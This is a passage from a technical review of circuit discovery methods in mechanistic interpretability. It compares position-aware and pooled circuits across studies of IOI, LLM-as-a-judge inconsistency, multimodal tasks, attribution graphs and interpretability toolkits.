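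These results are compatible with the ones from 2025, because Miller and colleagues held a circuit's components fixed and changed the test, while Haklay and colleagues searched for a new circuit at each size. Haklay and colleagues also follow the main recommendation of the earlier work, since they ablate edges and, for positional circuits, do so at specific positions. But the overshoot is a reason to judge soft faithfulness by how close it is to 1 instead of treating higher scores as better. Hard faithfulness avoids this problem, so it is the better choice for the main comparison.

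Haklay and colleagues used only one kind of replacement activation for each task, although the scores of the hand-found IOI circuit depended on that choice. Miller and colleagues also found that this circuit's score under mean ablation rose steadily as they averaged over more prompts. The Winobias averages come from only 16 examples, so a larger set might change the Winobias curves. This need not change which kind of circuit scores higher, since both are tested with the same ablation. But the number of edges needed to reach a given score could change a lot, and nobody has reported whether the gap between positional and pooled circuits stays the same size.

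Scores also vary with the order of names. The hand-found IOI circuit scored consistently higher on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts. The main IOI results from 2025 use only ABBA prompts, but the BABA results in the appendix show similar trends.

Averages can also hide large errors on single prompts. In the tests of the hand-found IOI circuit, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and some scores were far outside that range. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have low variance over the prompts of its task, because very high scores can offset very low ones and produce a respectable average. They encourage researchers to report the worst case as well as the average.

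In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, De Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the prompts on which the predictions of the published IOI, Greater-Than and docstring circuits differed most from the full model's. They replaced the activations outside each circuit with values from other inputs and measured the difference in predictions by KL divergence. The IOI and docstring circuits failed to behave like the full model even on ordinary prompts from their own tasks.

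The 2025 curves show averages over the test prompts. A hard faithfulness of 0.9 would mean that the circuit gave a different answer from the model on about 50 of 500 prompts. Those 50 could be scattered at random, or they could all come from one or two sentence templates that the circuit gets wrong. Since positional circuits keep fewer copies of each edge, they have less redundancy when a prompt is unusual, so their worst cases could be worse than those of pooled circuits with the same average, and the published curves would not show it.

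### The argument from expressive power

Haklay and colleagues also argue that ignoring positions makes no sense in principle. They cite a 2024 paper in which William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that transformers can solve more kinds of problems if they generate intermediate tokens before answering. Haklay's team suggests that accounting for positions can similarly make interpretability methods more expressive, because the methods can then describe a different mechanism at each token.

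The theorem gives little support to this conclusion. It concerns what a transformer can compute when it may write down intermediate results and read them back, whereas circuit discovery aims to describe the computation of one trained model. In all three tasks, the researchers examine a single prediction that the model makes without generating intermediate tokens. The theorem would still hold if every circuit in the literature were pooled. The word "expressive" also changes meaning between the two claims, from the set of problems a transformer can solve to the set of descriptions an interpretability method can produce.

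Every pooled circuit is also a positional circuit that includes each of its edges at every token. So if researchers could find the most faithful circuit of every size, counting edges per token, the best positional circuit would be at least as faithful as the best pooled circuit of the same size. The setup of the comparison therefore guarantees part of the 2025 result. The experiments show that an approximate search can find good positional circuits in practice. This was not certain, because the larger positional graph creates many more chances for scoring errors to make the search choose the wrong edges.

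The same reasoning applies to any finer division of the model. Splitting each MLP into its neurons would also allow circuits that the coarser graph cannot express. The best of these would be at least as faithful as the best coarser circuits of the same size, if researchers measured each MLP's size by its number of neurons. So this reasoning doesn't establish that token positions are the right level of detail, which depends on whether the extra detail is worth the longer description and whether it reveals something about the mechanism that a pooled circuit hides.

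Haklay and colleagues propose one test that would not involve counting edges. It uses distributed alignment search, a method for checking whether a model represents a particular variable, such as the name that repeats, at a particular place in its activations. The method already lets researchers specify token positions. The test would run it once with positions separate and once with positions combined, to see whether the separate version gives stronger results.

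## Matched prompts, named regions and single-prompt graphs

Many researchers keep track of positions without writing a schema. Some count tokens from the end of the prompt. Others divide each prompt into a few large regions, such as an image and the question about it, or draw a separate graph for every prompt. These approaches take less preparation, but aligning positions becomes a problem again when researchers combine or compare results from different prompts.

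### Counting tokens from the end

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Nils Feldhus and colleagues, uses PEAP to study language models that grade text. Such models can give contradictory answers when the answer format changes. Gemma-3-12B, for example, rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Feldhus and colleagues wanted to find where in the model this inconsistency arises.

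The study used five models from the Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models rated how grammatical a sentence is, how consistent a hypothesis is with a premise, how similar two sentences are, how helpful a response is, and how positive a Yelp review is. Every prompt contains the text, then a fixed instruction, then "Rating:".

The clean and counterfactual prompts share a template, but one contains a text that deserves a high rating and the other a text that deserves a low one. PEAP subtracts activations token by token, so the researchers paired only texts that produced prompts of equal length. This left 145 pairs for grammar, 189 for similarity and up to 500 for premises and hypotheses.

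Prompts from different pairs still vary in length. To combine their scores, Feldhus and colleagues number positions from the end, so the last token is −1 in every prompt. The instruction is the same throughout a task, so each of its tokens also has the same number in every prompt. Each instruction token therefore acts as its own span, without any labeling.

Counting positions from the end of the prompt would fail on IOI. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the second "John" is at −5. In "Then, Michael and Matthew had a long argument, and afterwards Matthew said to", the second "Matthew" is at −3, where the first prompt has "a". Counting from the end works best when everything that varies comes before a fixed ending.

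Even in the grading prompts, the premise and hypothesis align poorly across examples, because a longer hypothesis pushes the premise further from the end. Suppose a head reads from the premise's verb when it processes the hypothesis's verb, and this edge scores 1 in every example. If the verbs fall equally often at ten different combinations of positions, the edge averages 0.1 at each, while an edge within the instruction keeps its full score.

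The ranking may therefore favor edges near the end of the prompt, although Feldhus and colleagues chose PEAP partly because grading requires a model to compare separate parts of a text. The effect can't be overwhelming, because their circuits include many MLPs at the text's tokens.

### Value edges and the direction of a pair

For edges between tokens, Feldhus and colleagues score only the route through the value vector. With $z_t$ for a head's output before the matrix $W_O$, $M$ for the expected rating, and a star for the counterfactual run, the score is

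$$g = m\; a_{ts}\,(v_s - v_s^*)^\top\, \nabla_{z_t} M(x'), \qquad m = \mathrm{sgn}\bigl(M(x) - M(x')\bigr)$$

They take the gradient on the counterfactual prompt $x'$, so the score estimates the effect of restoring a clean value there. Haklay and colleagues did the reverse, and also scored key and query edges between tokens. Without those edges, a circuit can show that a head reads an ungrammatical word but not how the head came to attend to it. If attention differs between the clean and counterfactual prompts, the value edge's score misses the effect of that difference.

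The factor $m$ is the polarity correction. The better text is in the clean prompt in half of the pairs and in the counterfactual in the other half, so without $m$ an edge's scores from the two halves would cancel out.

The sign of $m$ comes from the model's ratings, not the dataset's labels. If the model rates the ungrammatical sentence higher, the correction treats that sentence as the better one, so the circuit describes how the model reaches its judgment, whether or not that judgment is right. When the two ratings are almost equal, the sign may be little more than chance.

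### Recovering a judgment from 200 edges

To test a circuit, the researchers ran the model on the counterfactual prompt and restored the $k$ highest-scoring edges to their clean values, each at its own position. They then measured how much of the gap between the two ratings this recovered:

$$F(k) = \frac{M(C_k) - M(x')}{M(x) - M(x')}$$

Here $M(C_k)$ is the expected rating after restoration. If the clean rating is 4.5, the counterfactual rating is 1.5 and the restored edges bring it to 4.2, the score is 0.9. Feldhus and colleagues report the median over pairs and skip pairs with a gap below 0.05, because a tiny denominator can make the ratio very large.

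In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the gap. The graph for the grammar task in Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million edges, so 200 is about 0.014% of them. That model reached a median recovery of 0.96 with 25 edges on premises and hypotheses, and 0.95 with 100 edges on grammar. Randomly chosen edges recovered almost none of the gap.

These numbers are much smaller than the circuit sizes that Haklay and colleagues tested, but the tests differ. Restoring an edge gives it the value from the clean run, whatever the other edges carry. On the helpfulness task, restoring only five edges recovered the whole gap in Gemma-3-27B, which Feldhus and colleagues attribute to a few edges in deep layers. Those edges may carry a judgment that the rest of the model has already computed, and restoring them puts that judgment into the counterfactual run. In Haklay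 and colleagues' 2025 test, each node in the circuit had to compute its output from what the circuit itself supplied. So even if restoring 200 edges is enough to pass on a judgment, a circuit of that size may be too small to compute it.

The failures came from Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma recovered almost nothing on helpfulness or Yelp reviews. Llama's scores rose slowly on premises and hypotheses, and on Yelp reviews they peaked at about 0.40 and then fell.

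Feldhus and colleagues think Gemma-3-12B mixes judgment with factual knowledge. When they set the components it uses for judging to zero, its accuracy on questions about clinical knowledge fell from 79% to 18%, compared with 56% when they removed an equal number of random components. In the other four models, removing the judging components lowered accuracy on these questions no more than removing random ones.

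Limited data may have contributed. For Yelp reviews in Gemma-3-12B, circuits from two halves of 145 pairs overlapped by only 22%, which rose to 46.5% with 500 pairs. Alignment alone is an unlikely explanation, because Gemma-3-27B succeeded on both tasks with prompts aligned the same way.

### Agreement with other methods

Feldhus and colleagues also traced circuits with a variant they call LRPEAP. It keeps PEAP's edges and positions but replaces the ordinary gradient in the backward pass with fixed rules for passing credit back through normalisation and other nonlinear steps. For a smaller comparison, they ran ACDC on ten pairs of prompts from the premise task and its classification version. The table gives the overlap between the methods' top 200 edges, calculated as the number of edges in both lists divided by the number in either.

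| Comparison | Qwen2.5-7B, edges | Qwen2.5-7B, components | Gemma-3-12B, edges | Gemma-3-12B, components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEAP and LRPEAP, ten tasks | 43% | 55% | 41% | 54% |
| PEAP and LRPEAP, ten pairs of prompts | 31% | 55% | 21% | 37% |
| PEAP and ACDC, ten pairs of prompts | 3% | 16% | 2% | 31% |

The ten tasks are the five rating tasks and a classification version of each. An overlap of 43% means that two lists of equal length share about 60% of their edges.

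The agreement with LRPEAP shows that the circuits don't depend entirely on one way of computing gradients. It provides less evidence about the choices both methods share, such as numbering positions from the end and leaving out key and query edges.

According to Feldhus and colleagues, the comparison with ACDC supports the same conclusion. The edge overlap is about eight to eleven times what they expect by chance, but chance overlap is tiny in such a large graph. Two lists of 200 edges with an overlap of 3% share only about twelve edges. Low overlap doesn't necessarily mean that either circuit is wrong, because in the copying task ACDC alone found different circuits from different datasets, and they worked about equally well. But the comparison only weakly confirms that PEAP found the right edges.

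Rewording only the instruction changed the circuits about as much as switching between two halves of the data did. Renaming the labels that introduce each text, for example from "Premise" to "Statement A", changed them more. For sentence similarity in Qwen2.5-7B, the overlap with the original top 50 edges was 62% after the instruction was reworded and 18% after the labels were also renamed. The labels therefore seem to be more than formatting. The model may gather information about a text at these tokens, in which case a schema that treated them as filler would hide part of the circuit.

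### Comparing tasks without positions

Feldhus and colleagues rank edges with their positions but drop the positions before comparing circuits. They need to because the tasks have different instructions, so the token at position −10 may be "how" in one and "scale" in another. Two circuits then share an edge if it connects the same components in both, even if the positions differ.

Their main result depends on this comparison. For each task, they found one circuit for a rating from 1 to 5 and another for a classification such as "Yes" or "No". They call the shared part the Latent Evaluator and the rest Task Formatters. For grammar in Gemma-3-12B, three of the 17 heads they analyzed belonged to both circuits, nine only to the rating circuit and five only to the classification circuit.

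If positions were ignored, a head would count as shared even if it compared words in the sentence for one format and wrote the answer at the last token for the other. Feldhus and colleagues partly address this by plotting, for individual prompts, which tokens each head reads from and writes to. All three shared heads work near the end of the prompt and mostly pass information from the instruction to the last token in both formats. The plots support calling these three heads shared, but the researchers judged the patterns by eye.

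They also copied the shared components' activations from a prompt that received a high rating into a classification prompt that would normally get a negative answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the answer to positive in at least 99% of cases on four of the five tasks. It worked far less well in most models, and in 16 of the 24 model-task combinations tested, fewer than half of the answers changed.

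They conclude that the judgment itself is stable and that inconsistency arises when the model converts it into an answer. They acknowledge that the failures may also occur because the shared components represent the judgment differently in each format.

### Three regions for images and text

Dividing prompts into a few large regions can be enough to compare them even when their tokens can't be aligned one by one. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025, *Same Task, Different Circuits*) studied models that accept both images and text and usually do better when a task is given as text. For example, Gemma-3-12B counted words in a list correctly 89.3% of the time, but objects in a picture 73.4%.

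The researchers built text and image versions of five tasks and divided each prompt into three regions. The data region holds the image or its text equivalent, such as "book tree book cup cup ball tree". The query region holds the question, such as how many times "tree" appears. The generation position is the last token, where the model produces its answer.

Their circuits consist of nodes instead of edges, and each node is an attention head or a single MLP neuron at one position. To score a node, they multiplied the difference between its clean and counterfactual activations by a gradient averaged over five points. They took the absolute value for each prompt before averaging across prompts, so that effects could not cancel. They then kept the smallest share of top-scoring nodes that reached 80% faithfulness, which averaged 7% of nodes for text and 15% for images. Images take up more tokens,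 so a circuit needs more nodes to cover them.

Averaging over prompts still required every position to play the same role throughout a task, so Nikankin and colleagues discarded or altered prompts that did not fit:

- In the text version of a task about famous people and places, they kept only names that made the opening, "Consider" plus the name, exactly five tokens long.
- They cut descriptions of happy, sad or neutral scenes to 20 tokens and discarded shorter ones.
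- In a task about colored objects in a row, they mentioned colors but not shapes, because names of shapes vary in length. They also required one-token names for colors, which left 472 text prompts for the model Pixtral-12B, compared with 1,865 for each of the other two models.

The templates align text better than images. The top left patch always has the same position, but it may show a banana in one image and an empty table in another.

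The same question appears in the text and image versions, so its tokens match almost one for one. A word in a list has no matching patch, however, so in the data region Nikankin and colleagues compared only which heads and neurons appeared in each circuit. They corrected all the overlaps for chance:

$$\text{normalised overlap} = \frac{\text{overlap} - \text{random overlap}}{1 - \text{random overlap}}$$

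If two circuits overlap by 30% and random circuits of the same sizes overlap by 10%, the normalised overlap is 22%.

To test whether different nodes did the same work, they also swapped nodes between the two circuits one region at a time. For example, they ran the text task with the image circuit's nodes in the query region and the text circuit's nodes in the data region and at the last token.

| Region | Normalised overlap between text and image circuits | Faithfulness after the exchange |
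|---|---|---|
| Data | About 0% | Falls to the level of random nodes |
| Query | 12% | Stays high |
| Generation | 38% | Stays high |

The query region is the clearest example of different nodes performing the same function. The text and image circuits share only about an eighth of their nodes there, after correction for chance, but either set works in either circuit. Comparing the nodes alone would have suggested that the model processes the question differently for text and images. Bayat Makou and colleagues later also concluded from their copying task that different nodes can perform the same function.

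The data region differs between the two formats in both structure and function, but the test there was less precise. The researchers exchanged its nodes by making each head or neuron active at every data position. The result therefore shows that the two formats depend on different components in this region, but not at which words or patches those components matter.

### Moving image representations to earlier layers

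Nikankin and colleagues used the difference in the data region to design an intervention. In later layers, the activations at image tokens become more useful as they grow more similar to the activations at the matching text. But this happens too late to benefit the rest of the prompt, because attention heads at the question tokens have already read much of the image information they use.

The researchers ran the model once, saved the activations at the image tokens from a later layer, and ran it again with those activations inserted into an earlier layer. They did not patch the question or the last token. On average this raised accuracy on image tasks by 4.6 percentage points and closed about 32% of the gap with text.

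The gain varied widely around this average. It was 17.8 points for sentiment in Pixtral-12B, but at most 2.4 points for recognising people and places. The researchers tried many combinations of layers and reported the best one for each model and task, so the reported gain is probably larger than it would have been with layers chosen in advance.

The extra computation might have helped by itself, so they applied the same procedure to the text tokens in text prompts. The gains were smaller in about 79% of the settings. On 3,000 questions about images from VQAv2, a standard dataset, the three models improved by 3.2 to 4.6 points.

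The coarse division was enough for this purpose because the intervention treats all image tokens alike. Studying how the model counts three bananas would require knowing which patches contain them.

### Graphs of a single prompt

Studying one prompt at a time avoids the need to align token positions across prompts. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), which introduced attribution graphs. Their method replaces a model's MLPs with transcoders, networks that approximate the MLPs' output using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any token. Each active feature at each token position is a separate node, so a feature active at two tokens appears twice. The graph also has nodes for the input tokens, the possible outputs, and the error between the transcoders' output and the MLPs' output.

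To draw the edges, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention weights and the scale of each normalisation step fixed at their values for that prompt. Everything between one feature and the next is then linear, so they can calculate the direct effects without a Taylor approximation. Suppose a feature at position $s$ has activation $\alpha$ and writes in the direction $d$, and a later feature at $t$ responds to the direction $r$. Leaving out normalisation, the effect through a single head is

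$$\alpha\; a_{ts}\; r^\top W_O W_V\, d$$

An edge sums such effects over every route from one feature to the other, including routes through several heads. It shows that information moved from one token to another, but not which heads moved it.

Holding attention fixed also leaves out part of the explanation. Xu and colleagues derived a formula for the influence of one token on another, with one term for influence through the value and one for influence through the key. A graph with fixed attention weights keeps the value term but drops the key term, along with any influence through the query.

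In IOI, the S-Inhibition Heads change the queries of the Name Mover Heads and turn their attention away from "John". The Name Mover Heads therefore copy "Mary" to the output. With attention fixed, the graph can show that information from "Mary" raises the score of the right name. But it leaves out the S-Inhibition Heads' effect on attention, because the fixed attention weights already include it. The graph therefore would not explain how the model chose between the names.

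PEAP's key and query edges describe this step, although they identify heads instead of features. Like attribution graphs, the value-only scores that Feldhus and colleagues used omit this step.

### Tracing where attention comes from

Franco and colleagues (2026) focus on attention. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe their method, ACC++, as tracing circuits from one forward pass, without patching, using a singular value decomposition (SVD) of each head's query and key matrices.

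An SVD splits a matrix into a sum of simple terms. With $h_t$ for the residual stream at position $t$, and leaving out normalisation and constant terms, a head's attention score is

$$b_{ts} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\, h_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, h_s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_j \sigma_j\, (u_j^\top h_t)(w_j^\top h_s)$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the learned matrices for queries and keys, and the SVD gives the strengths $\sigma_j$ and the directions $u_j$ and $w_j$. Each term multiplies how far the residual stream at $t$ points in one direction by how far the stream at $s$ points in another. A head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 such terms.

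If a few terms supply most of the score, researchers can look for their sources. Because the residual stream is a sum of earlier outputs, they can calculate how much each earlier component contributed along $u_j$ at the reading token and along $w_j$ at the token it reads from. For a Name Mover Head in IOI, this calculation could show that the S-Inhibition Heads are a source of the query at the last token, which is the connection that attribution graphs leave out.

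However, a large contribution to an attention score may not affect the answer, so researchers still need an intervention to establish that a traced connection matters.

Franco and colleagues found that the circuits for individual IOI prompts fall into recurring groups, which they call prompt families. Bayat Makou and colleagues take this to suggest that some of the instability in circuits for whole tasks comes from systematic differences between templates.

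### Combining the graphs

To decide whether two prompts belong to the same family, researchers need to measure how similar the prompts' circuits are, which again raises the problem of aligning positions across prompts. Matching nodes by token number can make the same mechanism look different in two prompts, while ignoring positions makes a head look the same whether it acts at the repeated name or at the last token.

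*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* represents each prompt as a list of edge scores, groups prompts with similar lists, and then searches for a circuit in each group. The lists are easy to compare because every prompt has the same edges in a pooled graph, so every list has the same length. In the unrolled graph, longer prompts would have longer lists, so researchers would first need to align the prompts with a schema or some other method.

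Averaging without such groups can join separate mechanisms into one circuit. The researchers tested this with addition and with entity binding, a task in which a model reads which object is in each box and then names the contents of one box. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on addition alone had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, where a circuit found on entity binding alone scored slightly lower, at 0.60. The mixed-task circuit's high faithfulness therefore did not reveal that it combined two mechanisms. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit.

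Something similar can happen within a single task. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for prompts that ask about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts, but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth. The circuit is pooled, so it includes each chosen edge at every token. If the model used the same components for both questions, just at different tokens, the circuit should have transferred well. The drop suggests the model relies on partly different components depending on where the object is in the list.

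A schema might not reveal this difference. One with a single span for "the object in question" would align the first and eighth objects because they have the same role, and would average over the two mechanisms. Matching tokens by role and grouping prompts by mechanism are separate steps, and a positional circuit for varied text may need both.

### Benchmarks and toolkits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, compares circuit discovery methods on a fixed set of tasks. Both Feldhus and colleagues and Nikankin and colleagues took their faithfulness measure from MIB and applied it to components or edges at separate positions. This works because the measure depends only on the model's output with and without the circuit. Ranking positional and pooled circuits together would be harder, because the result could depend on how the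 benchmark counts a pooled circuit's edges.

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present CircuitKIT, a library with thirteen discovery algorithms, in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. PEAP is one of seven they class as research tier, meaning they have validated it only on IOI in GPT-2. The six stable algorithms, including EAP and ACDC, have also run on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models.

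All thirteen algorithms produce the same kind of record, which later steps use to test the circuit or change the model. Seth and colleagues say it holds the task, the model, the algorithm and its settings, the level of detail (whole heads and MLPs, or single neurons) and a score for each component. They list no entry for token positions, so although a user can run PEAP in CircuitKIT, the shared format seems designed for one score per component.

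This suits the library's main uses of circuits. It can remove the components with the lowest scores, store some of them at lower numerical precision, or retrain only the most important ones. All three change the model's weights, and a head uses the same weights at every token. A researcher who learns that a head matters only at the second "John" cannot prune it from the rest of the sentence. Positional scores are more useful for changing activations while the model runs, as Nikankin and colleagues did at image tokens. CircuitKIT includes a module for steering activations, which could in principle act only at chosen positions if the record specified them.
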